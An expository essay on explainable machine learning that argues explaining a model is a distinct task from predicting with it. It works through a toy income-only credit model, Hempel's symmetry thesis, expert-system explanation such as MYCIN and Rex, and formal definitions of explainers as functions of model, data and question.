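# Explaining a machine learning model as a separate problem from predicting with it

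## Predictors, explainers and a small example

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples and then applies to new cases. Lenders use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk of disease, and some courts to predict who will reoffend. The output is a class or a number, and the people it affects often want to know more. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a paper that tries to bring many explanation methods into one framework, opens with an applicant whom an automated credit-scoring system has turned down. Such an applicant wants to know why, whether the decision was fair, and what would have to change to get a different one.

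The field that tries to explain machine learning models is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) or interpretable machine learning. Christoph Molnar, in the *Introduction* to his textbook on the subject, dates its rapid growth to around 2015, although statisticians have used linear regressions, whose coefficients they can read directly, since the early nineteenth century. Researchers still disagree about whether an explanation is something a model has because of its form or something a person computes from a model, some data and a question.

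### Learning a function, and asking about it

Most of the models concerned come from supervised learning. For example, a lender has records of past loans. Each record lists facts about the borrower (the *features*, which together make up the input x) and whether the loan was repaid (the outcome y). A learning algorithm searches a family of functions for one, f, whose outputs f(x) are close to the recorded outcomes. Since a function can fit old records closely and still fail on new applicants, the lender sets some records aside at random before training and measures accuracy on those.

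This kind of accuracy does not measure how f works. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the usual scores can be calculated from the predictions and the true outcomes alone. Molnar describes an image classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, a flaw that did not lower its test-set performance.

The trained function f is the *predictor*. Lipton's example is the credit score from the American company FICO, which trains its models by logistic regression. Each model adds weighted features, such as the debt ratio and the number of late payments, and converts the sum into a probability.

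An *explainer* is a procedure that takes a predictor, usually with some data and an input, and returns an *explanation*. A simple example is permutation feature importance, which Molnar describes in his chapter *Methods Overview*. To find out how much a credit model relies on the debt ratio, an analyst shuffles the debt-ratio column in a sample of loan records, so that each borrower is given another borrower's value. The analyst then runs the predictor on the shuffled records and measures how much its error rises. That rise is the explanation, and it is *global* because it describes the predictor's behaviour across a whole dataset.

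A *local* explanation concerns one output. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, describes a change to one applicant's features, such as two fewer late payments, that would have turned a refusal into an approval. The next applicant may need a different change, which the first applicant's counterfactual does not identify.

Permutation importance and counterfactuals are *post-hoc* explanations because they work on a predictor that is already trained. The alternative is to restrict the family of functions before training, so that whatever the algorithm finds will be an *interpretable model*. The standard example is a small decision tree, which applies a handful of yes-or-no tests on income, debts and late payments that a loan officer can follow from the top of the page to the decision. The tree must be small to be easy to follow. Lipton observes that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of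 rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so choosing a type of model that is usually considered interpretable does not guarantee that anyone can read the result.

A *black box* is a predictor whose workings are hidden from the person asking or too complex for that person to follow. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* includes both cases. Large neural networks are black boxes because of their complexity, since a single prediction can take millions of multiplications. Whether a predictor is a black box also depends partly on who is asking. A short scoring formula that a bank keeps secret is a black box to the applicant but may be an interpretable model to the bank's own staff.

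A common way to explain a black box is to build a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates it. Cynthia Rudin, a critic of the practice, wrote in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that "explanation" most commonly means such a second model. Mittelstadt finds that usage confusing. He treats the surrogate as a tool for deriving statements about the original model, and he considers those statements the explanation.

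### What "interpretable" and "explainable" mean

The literature does not use "interpretable" and "explainable" consistently enough for readers to sort papers by these terms. Rudin and colleagues complain in a survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and the reverse, and say that they have trouble following the literature themselves. Zhong finds three positions on how the words relate. Some authors hold that if a model's workings are transparent, its outputs can be explained by default, so interpretability comes first. Others hold that explainable models are always interpretable but that interpretable models do not always yield valid explanations. A third group uses the words interchangeably. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguish the two terms but say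 in the same paragraph that they will not keep to the distinction.

Authors who distinguish explanation from interpretation can make roughly the same distinction with the terms swapped. A table of definitions from the literature in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) includes Broniatowski's, which reserves "explanation" for an accurate description of the mechanism that led to an output, and "interpretation" for relating that output to the user's goals and background knowledge. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), a paper for physicists, instead uses interpretability for the mechanism and explainability for connecting the model to what the scientific domain already knows. The confusion extends beyond theorists. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an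 interview study of people who work on language technology, most participants thought it important to have common definitions.

Lipton had already argued that "interpretability" has several meanings of its own, apart from any confusion with its synonym. He divides them into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else one can learn from it. He then divides transparency by what a person is supposed to understand.

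- *Simulatability* applies to the whole model. A person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time.
- *Decomposability* applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can put into words, as when one node of a tree stands for "blood pressure over 150".
- *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. For linear models one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, and for deep networks nobody could offer comparable guarantees when Lipton wrote.

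A model can have some of these properties without the others. A linear model with thousands of features is no longer simulatable, and one with elaborately engineered features is no longer decomposable, though the training procedure is as transparent as before. Humans have none of the three properties. People do give reasons for their decisions afterwards, and Lipton allows that this may count as post-hoc interpretability, but warns that we may decide by one process and explain by another. The familiar claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks is therefore true on some of these meanings and false on others, and Lipton asks anyone who makes such a claim to define interpretability first.

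The text below follows his advice. *Interpretable* describes only a predictor restricted in form so that people can read it. *Explanation* means what an explainer returns, whether it concerns one output or the whole model. (In the *Interpretability* chapter of an earlier edition, Molnar used the word only for single predictions.) *Explainable* appears only where an author uses it.

### Something a model has, or something one computes

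Two views differ on what an explanation is. On the *property view*, a model has, contains or is its own explanation, whatever anyone asks of it. Some of the definitions that Zschech and colleagues collected reflect this view. One calls explainability "a property of an algorithm", and another suggests that interpretability may be a passive characteristic of the artefact. Mumuni and Mumuni call linear models and decision trees self-explainable. On the *function view*, an explanation is the value of a function of a model, some data and a question, so changing any of them can change the explanation. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) takes this view, treating explanation algorithms as statistics, which are summaries computed from a function, a probability distribution and a data point.

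I do not think defining an explanation as "what an explainer returns" settles the dispute in favor of the function view. A defender of the property view can reply that the right explainer for an interpretable model is the trivial one, which returns the model itself. The two sides can still disagree about whether someone who has the model can learn what they wanted to know from it.

Molnar describes explanation as a separate layer on top of the model when the method needs only the predictor's inputs and outputs. In models that are interpretable by design, he says, the model and its explanation form a single layer. He admits that the distinction between these cases is blurred. Logistic regression usually counts as interpretable, but an analyst has to transform its coefficients to get odds ratios, and do further computation to say how a feature changes the probability itself.

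### A lender that looks only at income

A very small model makes the dispute easier to see. Suppose that a lender records two features for each applicant, income (x1) and rent (x2), and scores applicants by income alone:

f(x1, x2) = x1

The lender has standardised both features, rescaling each to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among applicants, the two features are jointly normal, so a scatter plot of them forms an elliptical cloud that is densest in the middle. Their correlation is 0.8, so people with high incomes mostly pay high rents. The applicant of interest is at (1, 1), with income and rent both one standard deviation above average, and receives a score of 1.

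A person can work out this predictor's output in a single step, and both of its inputs have plain meanings, so it is not a black box. If something about it is still hard to explain, the difficulty does not come from complexity.

Now the applicant asks: *does rent matter?*

The model's computation does not depend on rent. If income is held fixed, the score stays the same whatever the rent. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), which classifies the ways a feature can be irrelevant, calls this a global functional null, meaning that f equals some function of the other features everywhere. This follows from the formula alone, so it would hold whether or not rent and income were related among applicants.

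But the applicant might be asking about the information in the data. Someone who sees only an applicant's rent can guess the score better than someone who sees nothing, because rent is correlated with income and the score equals income. In that sense rent matters a good deal. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish the information a feature carries by itself (marginal relevance) from the information it adds once all the other features are known (conditional relevance). Rent carries information about the score by itself but adds none once income is known. This difference is due to the correlation, since they prove that a feature that is independent of the others and adds no information to them also carries none by itself.

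This matters in practice. Suppose the attribute were a legally protected one instead of rent, and a regulator required *demographic parity*, which means that predictions must be statistically independent of the attribute. The lender could truthfully reply that its formula never uses the attribute, but the model would still fail the test. Raskutti and colleagues equate demographic parity with marginal irrelevance, whereas the lender's defence is about which inputs the formula uses.

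The applicant may care most about whether lower rent would make them more likely to repay. The example can't settle this, though it seems plausible because rent uses up money that could go to the lender. The formula has no term for repayment, and the correlation of 0.8 is between rent and income. In the causal sense that Raskutti and colleagues define, rent is irrelevant only if intervening to change it, to any value, leaves the distribution of outcomes the same. Establishing that requires an experiment or assumptions about how the data arose. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) lists unjustified causal interpretation of a model among the standard mistakes, because ordinary supervised models only exploit associations.

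A feature can also change the score without affecting repayment. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of FICO's inputs, by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. Their score goes up, but their ability to pay does not change. Rent in the loan example could be the opposite case, important for repayment but not used in the score.

A lender deciding whether to collect rent data would instead be asking whether the best model it could train with rent would predict repayment better than the best it could train without it. Raskutti and colleagues call this risk-based relevance. It depends on the family of models and on how the lender counts errors, not on the present predictor f.

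The formula alone is enough to answer the question about computation. The question about information also requires a population of applicants, and the question about repayment requires facts about the world that are in neither the formula nor the joint distribution of income and rent. The property view looks strongest for questions that can be answered from the formula alone.

Other authors have drawn parts of the same distinction. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* (2021), Watson separates model-level explanations, which suit an audit of what an algorithm has learned, from system-level explanations of the natural process behind the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues give the case closest to the loan example in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which compares two ways of computing *feature attributions*, explanations that give each feature a number for its share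 in an output. They argue that a refused borrower needs numbers that reflect the bank's model, including a zero for any feature the model doesn't use. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about the particular model, and may want credit to spread to correlated genes the model left out.

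## Why explaining a model is a different task from predicting with it

The applicant in the loan example has a score of 1 and wants to know whether rent matters. The lender's predictor produced the score, but it accepts only an income and a rent as inputs, so nobody can put the question to it. Someone has to work on the predictor from outside, by reading its formula or by running it on other inputs. One can turn this observation into an argument:

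1. Two tasks are different if they differ in their inputs, their outputs and their tests of success.
2. Prediction takes an input x and returns a class or a number. It succeeds when that output matches the outcome y, such as whether the borrower repaid.
3. Explanation takes the predictor f itself, together with a question about it, and returns an answer. It succeeds when the answer is true of what f does and settles the question.
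4. Therefore explaining a model is a different task from predicting with it.

A difference in inputs would by itself be weak evidence that explanation and prediction are separate tasks, since a lender that adds rent data to its predictor is still predicting. The argument depends mostly on the two tasks having different tests of success. If passing one test guaranteed passing the other, a lender that had solved prediction would also have solved explanation, and the distinction would matter little in practice. The argument therefore needs cases in which one task succeeds and the other fails.

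### Accurate predictors without explanations, and the reverse

AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google's DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Protein scientists had struggled with this problem for decades, and the network's predictions came close to the shapes found by experiment. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, point out that AlphaFold2 does not explain how proteins fold, and that its own functioning in many ways needs explaining too. Explaining one would not explain the other, and the accuracy of the predictions did not explain how the network works.

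The reverse case would be a lender that approves every applicant with an even application number, which has nothing to do with repayment. If 800 of 1,000 applicants would repay, the lender can expect to approve about 400 of them, along with about 100 who would default, and to reject the other 400 good borrowers. It makes the right decision about half the time, which is worse than approving everyone. Yet the explanation "it approves even numbers" is complete and matches the lender's decision in all 1,000 cases.

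A refused applicant might find it easier to believe that the lender had doubts about their job. That explanation is more *plausible*, meaning that it looks more convincing to a person, but it is not *faithful*, because it doesn't accurately describe what the model does. The explanation about even numbers is faithful however bad the lender's decisions are, and it would be very useful to a manager deciding whether to scrap the model.

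Here the same short rule is both the predictor and its explanation. The argument allows this because it separates two tasks, not necessarily two objects. The lender can use the rule to decide about applicants and check it against repayments. If the lender also uses the rule to explain a decision to an applicant, it has to check the rule against its own decisions.

### Hempel's thesis and its counterexamples

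Philosophers of science have long debated whether explaining and predicting are distinct. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from particular facts and at least one universal law. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022) gives Hempel's example: a sample of mercury was placed in hot water, mercury is a metal, and all metals expand when heated, so the sample expanded. Anyone who knew the law and the facts beforehand could have predicted the expansion with the same argument. Hempel held that explanations and predictions have the same logical structure and differ only in timing, a view called the *symmetry thesis*, since people usually ask for explanations of what has happened and predictions of what has not.

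We can deduce a fact from laws and other facts without explaining it. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. The pole's height, the sun's position and the laws of light and geometry imply the shadow's length, and they also explain it. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, using the same laws and position of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that high.

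The philosopher Wesley Salmon described another case. John Jones is a man who takes birth control pills regularly. Men who take birth control pills regularly do not get pregnant, so John Jones does not get pregnant. The law is true and the deduction is valid, but the pills are irrelevant. Hempel's conditions require an explanation to include enough information to imply the conclusion, but they do not exclude irrelevant facts.

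Both examples count against the same half of the thesis, because they show that someone can make a prediction by a valid argument from true laws and still not have an explanation. Neither example involves an explanation that would have been useless for prediction, and Valentino and Freitas still consider predictive power necessary, though not sufficient, for an adequate explanation.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, traces the conflation of explanation and prediction back to Hempel and Oppenheim and follows its effects in statistics. She uses "explaining" to mean causal explanation. A researcher starts from a theory that one thing causes another, for instance that trust in an online shop makes people willing to buy from it, and tests the theory by fitting a statistical model to measurements. She uses "predicting" to mean producing the outcome for new cases from their measured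 inputs. A researcher who aims to explain wants a fitted function that matches the theory, while one who aims to predict will accept any function that gives good outputs, whether or not it represents a cause.

These aims can favour different models even when the theory is true. For squared error, the expected error of a prediction at a given input is a sum of three terms:

expected error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂)

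A model's expected squared prediction error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. No model can remove the noise in the outcome. Bias comes from fitting the wrong form of model, and variance from having only a sample to fit it on. Shmueli says that explanatory modelling concentrates on reducing bias, whereas predictive modelling tries to reduce bias and variance together. Suppose that a feature unrelated to the others raises the outcome by 0.1 for each standard deviation, but the sample is small and the estimate of this effect has a standard deviation of 0.2. For a case one standard deviation above average on that feature, leaving it out of the model adds a squared bias of 0.1² = 0.01, while including it adds a variance of 0.2² = 0.04, so the model predicts better without the feature even though the effect is real.

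Many researchers seem to have assumed, without checking, that a model with explanatory power would predict well. Shmueli and a colleague searched 1,072 papers published in two leading information-systems journals between 1990 and 2006. They found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, only seven of which included proper predictive modelling or testing.

These reasons concern explaining the world, and some of them are weaker when the thing to be explained is a model. Shmueli quotes two statisticians who observe that inferring the true structure and predicting well may be the same thing if the data are unlimited or free of noise. Someone who can run a predictor f is close to that position, because a deterministic f always returns the same output for the same input, and the analyst can try as many inputs as time and money allow. The trade-off between bias and variance is therefore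 a poor reason for separating the explanation of f from prediction with it. Shmueli also quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who advised researchers to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". This advice is more relevant to explaining a model, because Breiman treats understanding as a further task after building an accurate predictor.

The counterexamples carry over better. The applicant's score depends on income alone, so one can deduce from the score of 1 that the applicant's income is 1, but the score does not explain the income. The birth control pills have a counterpart in the generalisation that every applicant with an income of 1 and a rent of 1 gets a score of 1. This is true of f and gives the applicant's score correctly, but a lender who offered it as the reason would wrongly suggest that the rent affected the score.

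### MYCIN's traces and reconstructed explanations

Designers of expert systems faced this issue in practice. An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from a store of specialist knowledge, often in the form of if-then rules. According to *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994), MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, was one of the first to explain its actions. Users could ask *how* it had reached a conclusion, and it listed the rules it had applied. They could also ask *why* it had requested a piece of information, and it displayed the rule that required it. Both answers draw on a *trace*, a record of the program's steps, which is likely to be faithful because the program writes it as it carries them out.

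However, users found traces hard to follow. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues report in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that an early lesson from MYCIN and similar systems was that paraphrasing a program's chain of reasoning does not make it easy to understand. One reason may be that the rules leave out too much. Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, compare an expert system to compiled software, which runs perfectly well after the compiler has stripped out the programmers' comments.

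*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) gives an example from a system that plans how to cut metal parts on a lathe. One rule limits the cutting speed for rough cuts in cast iron, and an attached note explains that the tool would otherwise wear heavily. The system can plan with the limit alone, but an engineer who asks why the speed is so low needs the note. Kühn and Birk describe solving a problem and explaining the solution as related tasks that require overlapping but not identical knowledge.

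Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, went further and argued that explanation is itself a complex problem-solving process that depends on additional domain knowledge as well as the line of reasoning. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, repeated that traces suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. An effective explanation for users often had to reorganise the reasoning substantially.

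Wick and Thompson's system, Rex, left the expert system unchanged and started work after it had finished. Barzilay and colleagues write that Rex constructed a causal chain from the input data to the expert system's conclusion. To do this, it used its own representation of the domain, which was completely separate from the expert system's rules. Kühn and Birk add that one could set how closely the explanation had to follow the expert system's trace, to suit different audiences. Fennel and Johannes say that Wick and Thompson wanted an explainer that could solve the original problem by itself, and that its explanation might not reflect the expert system's reasoning at all. Wick defends this freedom by comparison with human experts, who cannot recall many details of how they solved a problem and so piece together an account from partial memories and other sources such as textbooks.

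Rex is good evidence that explanation can be a separate process with its own inputs, but weaker evidence that an explanation must be true of what the model does. Kühn and Birk, whose own tool ignores the trace, consider the objection that such explanations deceive the user. They accept it for developers who are checking the program, because those developers need a trace. But they argue that an ordinary user mainly wants to know whether the proposed plan is good. An explanation misleads that user if it supports a plan far from the best one, and a mismatch with the planner's own solution matters less.

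This reply shifts the explanation from the planner to the plan. An argument that a certain speed suits cast iron is about lathes and metal, and would be just as good if someone had picked the speed at random. Kühn and Birk recommend their tool for justifying solutions that a user or a human expert has constructed. They also quote Wick and Thompson, who define explanation as an operation that takes the operation of an information-processing system as its input and generates a description of it. They find that this definition suits traces well but gives a misleading picture of reconstruction. Under this definition, an account that ignores how the planner worked does not explain the planner, though it may soundly justify the plan.

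### Putting explanation inside problem solving

Wick later argued for a closer connection between explanation and problem solving. His 1994 article reports on a workshop at the 1993 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, where most participants agreed that explanation is a primary task on the same level as solving the problem. The idea had provoked heated discussion at workshops in 1988 and 1990.

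The participants described several ways to combine problem solving and explanation. Traditionally, the system solves the problem and then explains the solution. A more integrated system produces or uses explanations while it reasons, for example to simulate the effects of alternative decisions, but keeps its overall strategy. In the most integrated arrangement, an explanation can change the strategy. Wick compares this to describing a problem at work to someone else and noticing something one had missed. Similarly, an expert system that tried to justify a rule it had learned from experience might find exceptions that the learning process had missed.

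If Wick is right, explanation should not be treated as an addition to finished reasoning. Explanation and problem solving are still separate tasks, though. Suppose the system cannot justify a learned rule and replaces it. The old rule was rejected because no good argument supported it, but the new one will be judged by whether it gives correct answers in new cases. The feedback is useful because a rule can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Wick also recommends obtaining this feedback through reconstruction, which is a separate process.

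Barzilay and colleagues criticise Rex because it has to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning to find its causal chains. Their own program, which advises software engineers on security, reasons only once and fills in a second representation, used only for explanation, as it does so. In the program's rules, the relation "prevent" connects five things, including a defence, its location and the damage it prevents. In the second representation, it connects only a defence and a damage, which is closer to how people think. A single run can therefore produce both the advice and the explanation, although the designers still had to work out what each required.

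In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue for integrating prediction and explanation. They say that machine learning has separated the two and treats explanation largely as an afterthought. Their clearest evidence is an experiment in which other researchers trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately but consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. Posner et al. conclude that researchers cannot simply extract an explanatory structure after training, and that the training itself has to encourage it.

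This seems right if the goal is to discover laws of nature, which is their goal. They also say that interpretability research is about interpreting the model, not the world. A predictor that has not learned Newton's laws still computes its orbits somehow, and a correct description of that computation would be a faithful explanation of the predictor. The experiment is a reason for a physicist to want a different predictor, but it does not show that explaining the existing one is the same task as running it.

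### Whether explaining is just predicting the model

One might also accept that explanations have their own test of success but deny that the test is new. A natural way to check whether someone understands the lender's predictor is to describe some applicants and ask what scores they would get. On this view, an explanation is itself a predictor, g, which takes x and succeeds when g(x) matches f(x). Explaining a model is then ordinary prediction with the model's output in place of the outcome. The half of Hempel's thesis that the counterexamples did not challenge supports this view, since an explanation of f that did not help at all in predicting f's output would be a poor one.

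Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018), in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, use one model to predict and another to explain. The predictor is a neural network whose inputs are yes-or-no features defined in logic, such as whether a molecule contains a certain kind of ring. To explain the network's classification of a case, a second program looks for logical rules that reproduce the network's classes for that case and its near neighbours. In a standard exercise in telling eastbound trains from westbound ones, such a rule might classify a train as eastbound if it has a short, closed car. Srinivasan and colleagues found that logical models could approximate the network closely within a small region around the case.

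The objection is right about how people check many explanations, including surrogates. But even if explaining f is a kind of prediction, it has a different target from f. The rule about even application numbers predicts the lender's decisions perfectly but doesn't predict who will repay. A better explanation of a flawed predictor may have to reproduce more of the predictor's mistakes, whereas a lender improving the predictor would want to remove them.

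Agreement with f is not a sufficient test either, because a second copy of a neural network agrees with the first on every input and does nothing to explain it. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly point out that an exact translation of a network into symbols may be no easier to understand than the network. They also found that different logical explanations could reproduce the network's predictions equally well, so they chose among them using experts' judgements about which concepts were relevant. Those judgements concern the subject matter, though, and the network may not have used the concepts that the experts prefer. Choosing this way can therefore make an explanation more meaningful to an expert without making it more faithful to the network. The generalisation about applicants with an income of 1 and a rent of 1 also agrees with f on every score it covers, but it still misleads an applicant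 who asks about rent.

A defender could widen the objection to cover explanations that do not imitate f. A counterfactual, for example, implies that f would approve this applicant if they had two fewer late payments, which one can check by running f. Perhaps every true answer about a model's behaviour implies some result of this kind. In that wide sense, all explanations of a model make predictions about it, as any testable claim does about its subject. But explaining f still requires choosing which of the many possible predictions about it to make, and the right choice depends on what the applicant asked, while predicting only requires turning each x into a score.

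## Explanation as a function of model, data and question

The function view makes the applicant's question part of the definition of an explanation. It treats an explainer as a function in the mathematical sense: its *arguments* are the things it takes, and its value is the explanation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, describe explanation in this way, as a function from the thing to be explained to the information that explains it. (They use "explanation" for the process and the Latin word *explanans* for its output, so their explanation is an explainer in the terms used here.)

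This does not specify what "the thing to be explained" includes. More formal definitions list the arguments, but the shorter lists omit something that explainers use.

### The model and the input

Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, imagine a man called Bob whose loan application a machine learning system denies. They write an explainer as

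e: X × F → E

Here X is the set of possible inputs, F is the set of models under consideration, and E is the set of possible explanations. The explainer takes one input and one model, so e(x, f) is its explanation of model f at input x.

An explanation can depend on the model even when the input and output are fixed. *A Formal Approach to Explainability* (Wolf, Galanti and Hazan, 2019) defines an explanation as g(x, y), a blend of an input x and an output y. In the paper's example, a text explaining why an image shows broccoli combines what is visible in the picture with the known properties of broccoli. Suppose a second lender scores applicants by rent alone. Both lenders give the applicant at (1, 1) a score of 1, so x and y are the same, and a single g would have to return the same explanation for both. Wolf and colleagues avoid this by tying each g to one fixed model. Their explanations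 still depend on the model through the choice of g, but the notation doesn't show this. If the model f is an argument, one can apply the same explainer to both lenders and compare the results.

The contents of E depend on the features. People can reason about a change in income, so for such features Plumb and colleagues let E contain simple functions, usually linear, that predict how the model's output would change with the input. A single pixel in a photograph has no comparable meaning, so for images an explanation is a list of numbers, one per pixel, that shows which parts of the picture influenced the output.

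One of the most popular explainers of the first kind is LIME. It looks for the simple function g that minimises

average of (g(x′) − f(x′))² for x′ drawn from N_x, plus Ω(g)

N_x is a probability distribution over inputs near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty that can, for example, favour functions with few features. LIME's explanation therefore depends on N_x as well, although e lists only x and f as arguments. LIME needs this distribution because if N_x put all its weight on x itself, the constant function g = 1 would fit the lender's predictor perfectly at (1, 1) without using income. The analyst sets the neighbourhood in LIME, while another explainer, MAPLE, learns it from data, so its explanations depend on that data as well as on x and f.

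### Adding a distribution

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg make this dependence explicit in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They define a *statistic of a function* as

F(f, D, x)

where f is a function that turns d numbers into one, D is a probability distribution over inputs, and x is a single input. The value of F is a list of k numbers. An ordinary statistic, such as the mean, takes a large dataset and returns something simpler. F does the same for a complicated function. In practice D is usually a dataset, the *reference data*, and changing it can change the explanation even if f and x stay the same.

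Bordt and colleagues say that this definition covers most, if not all, local post-hoc explanation algorithms. An explainer does not have to use every argument. Suppose the lender approves applicants whose score is at least 1.5, so it refuses the applicant at (1, 1). One kind of counterfactual is the closest input that gets a different decision, where distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the features. Here that input is (1.5, 1), which raises income by 0.5 and leaves rent the same. Finding it requires f and x but not D. Permutation importance, by contrast, requires a dataset but no particular applicant.

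The question determines which function F to use and is not itself an argument of F, just as someone describing a country's incomes chooses the mean or the median according to what they want to know. Listing the question alongside the model and data is mathematically equivalent to having a different function for each question, but it makes it harder to overlook that two explainers with different outputs may be answering different questions. The individual input can then be part of the question, since "why did the lender refuse this applicant?" mentions one, while a question about the whole model does not.

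### Why-questions and their contexts

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a more general reason for including the question. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Philosophers had usually treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact, and van Fraassen added the context in which someone asks. On his account a why-question has three parts. The *topic* is the fact the asker wants explained. The *contrast class* contains that fact and the alternatives the asker has in mind. The *relevance relation* determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. The wording of a question often doesn't specify the last two, so the listener has to work them out from the context.

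The refused applicant can ask about the same refusal with different contrasts. If they ask why the lender refused rather than approved them, the answer is that their income of 1 is below the cut-off of 1.5. If they ask why it refused them but approved their sister, who pays the same rent, the answer is that her income is 1.6. If they ask why it refused them this month when it would have approved them last month, the answer may be that the lender has raised its cut-off, which is not a feature of the applicant. All three answers are true, but none would satisfy someone who had asked one of the other questions.

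Van Fraassen illustrated the relevance relation with a variation on the flagpole example, in which a builder chose a tower's height so that its shadow would reach a certain terrace. If someone asks about the builder's purpose, the shadow can explain the tower's height. One may reply that the builder's wish explains the height, not the shadow itself. Even so, a listener who did not realise the question was about purpose would give the wrong kind of answer. The question "Does rent matter?" is ambiguous in a similar way.

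Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen placed no restriction on the relevance relation. An astrologer could choose a relation under which the position of the planets at the applicant's birth counts as a reason for the refusal. A definition of explanation as an answer to a question therefore also needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Scoring an explanation by the queries it answers

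Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose such a test. (Their title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond.) They begin with a system C, which consists of a model f together with a distribution of inputs. A query q is any well-defined question about C, and q(C) is the true answer, which one could obtain by running or modifying the model. An interpretability *task* then consists of:

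- μ, a probability distribution over queries, which gives more weight to the ones that matter more.
- E, the class of allowed explanations, such as linear formulas or small decision trees.
- D, a measure of how far a proposed answer is from the true one.

An explanation e in E has to be something that one can use to answer queries, and S_e(q) is the answer that it gives to q. Its *risk* is its expected error. When the number of queries is finite, this is a weighted sum:

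L(e) = Σ μ(q) · D(q(C), S_e(q))

The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. Méloux and colleagues use D for a measure of error and include the distribution of inputs in C, whereas Bordt and colleagues use D for a distribution of inputs in their definition of a statistic of a function.

Suppose the applicant wants to know how the lender's score depends on income and rent. The allowed explanations are "the score is your income", "the score is your rent" and "the score is the average of the two". The queries are about the scores the lender would give to three possible applicants, and D is the absolute difference between the answers.

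| Query | True score | "Income" | "Rent" | "Average" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 1, rent 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Income 1, rent 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Income 0, rent 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If μ puts all its weight on the first query, every explanation has a risk of 0, so the applicant's own score does not distinguish between them. If μ gives the first query a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, the risks are 0 for income, 0.5 for rent and 0.25 for the average, so the income explanation is best. The astrologer's answer would do badly on this test, because the positions of the planets at the applicant's birth do not indicate how the score would change with income.

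These queries are all about what the model would do in some case. A why-question such as "why did the lender refuse me?" has no numerical answer to compare with q(C), so someone has to choose which queries an answer to it should enable the applicant to answer. For the contrast with the sister, these might be queries that swap one feature at a time between the two applicants. The formula applies only after this choice, and if the queries are badly chosen, an explanation can have low risk and still be useless to the applicant.

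### Whether the audience is another argument

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, argue that there is no single kind of intelligibility, because people with different interests and goals need different kinds. According to Corrêa de Araújo, de Almeida Maia and Pedrini (2025), in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position*, Zhou and Danks say that a model is interpretable for an audience, such as its engineers, its users or the people it affects, and not intrinsically. If Zhou and Danks are right, perhaps an explainer should also take the audience as an input.

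Zhong's framework, GFGE, takes a question, an audience and a context along with the model and the data, but the audience affects only the last step. The question has a type (such as why or what-if), a target, a contrast and any constraints, which makes it close to van Fraassen's why-question. The context includes which changes are possible for the applicant. The question and context determine what evidence the analyst collects from the model. In the last step, the analyst selects from this evidence and puts it into words for the audience.

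An advantage of this arrangement is that the facts do not vary with the listener. If the applicant and a regulator both ask whether the formula uses rent, the answer is no, though the regulator may want to see the code. Much of the variety that Zhou and Danks describe may come from people asking different questions, which the question argument already covers. An engineer wants to know where the model fails, for example, while an applicant wants to know how to get a loan.

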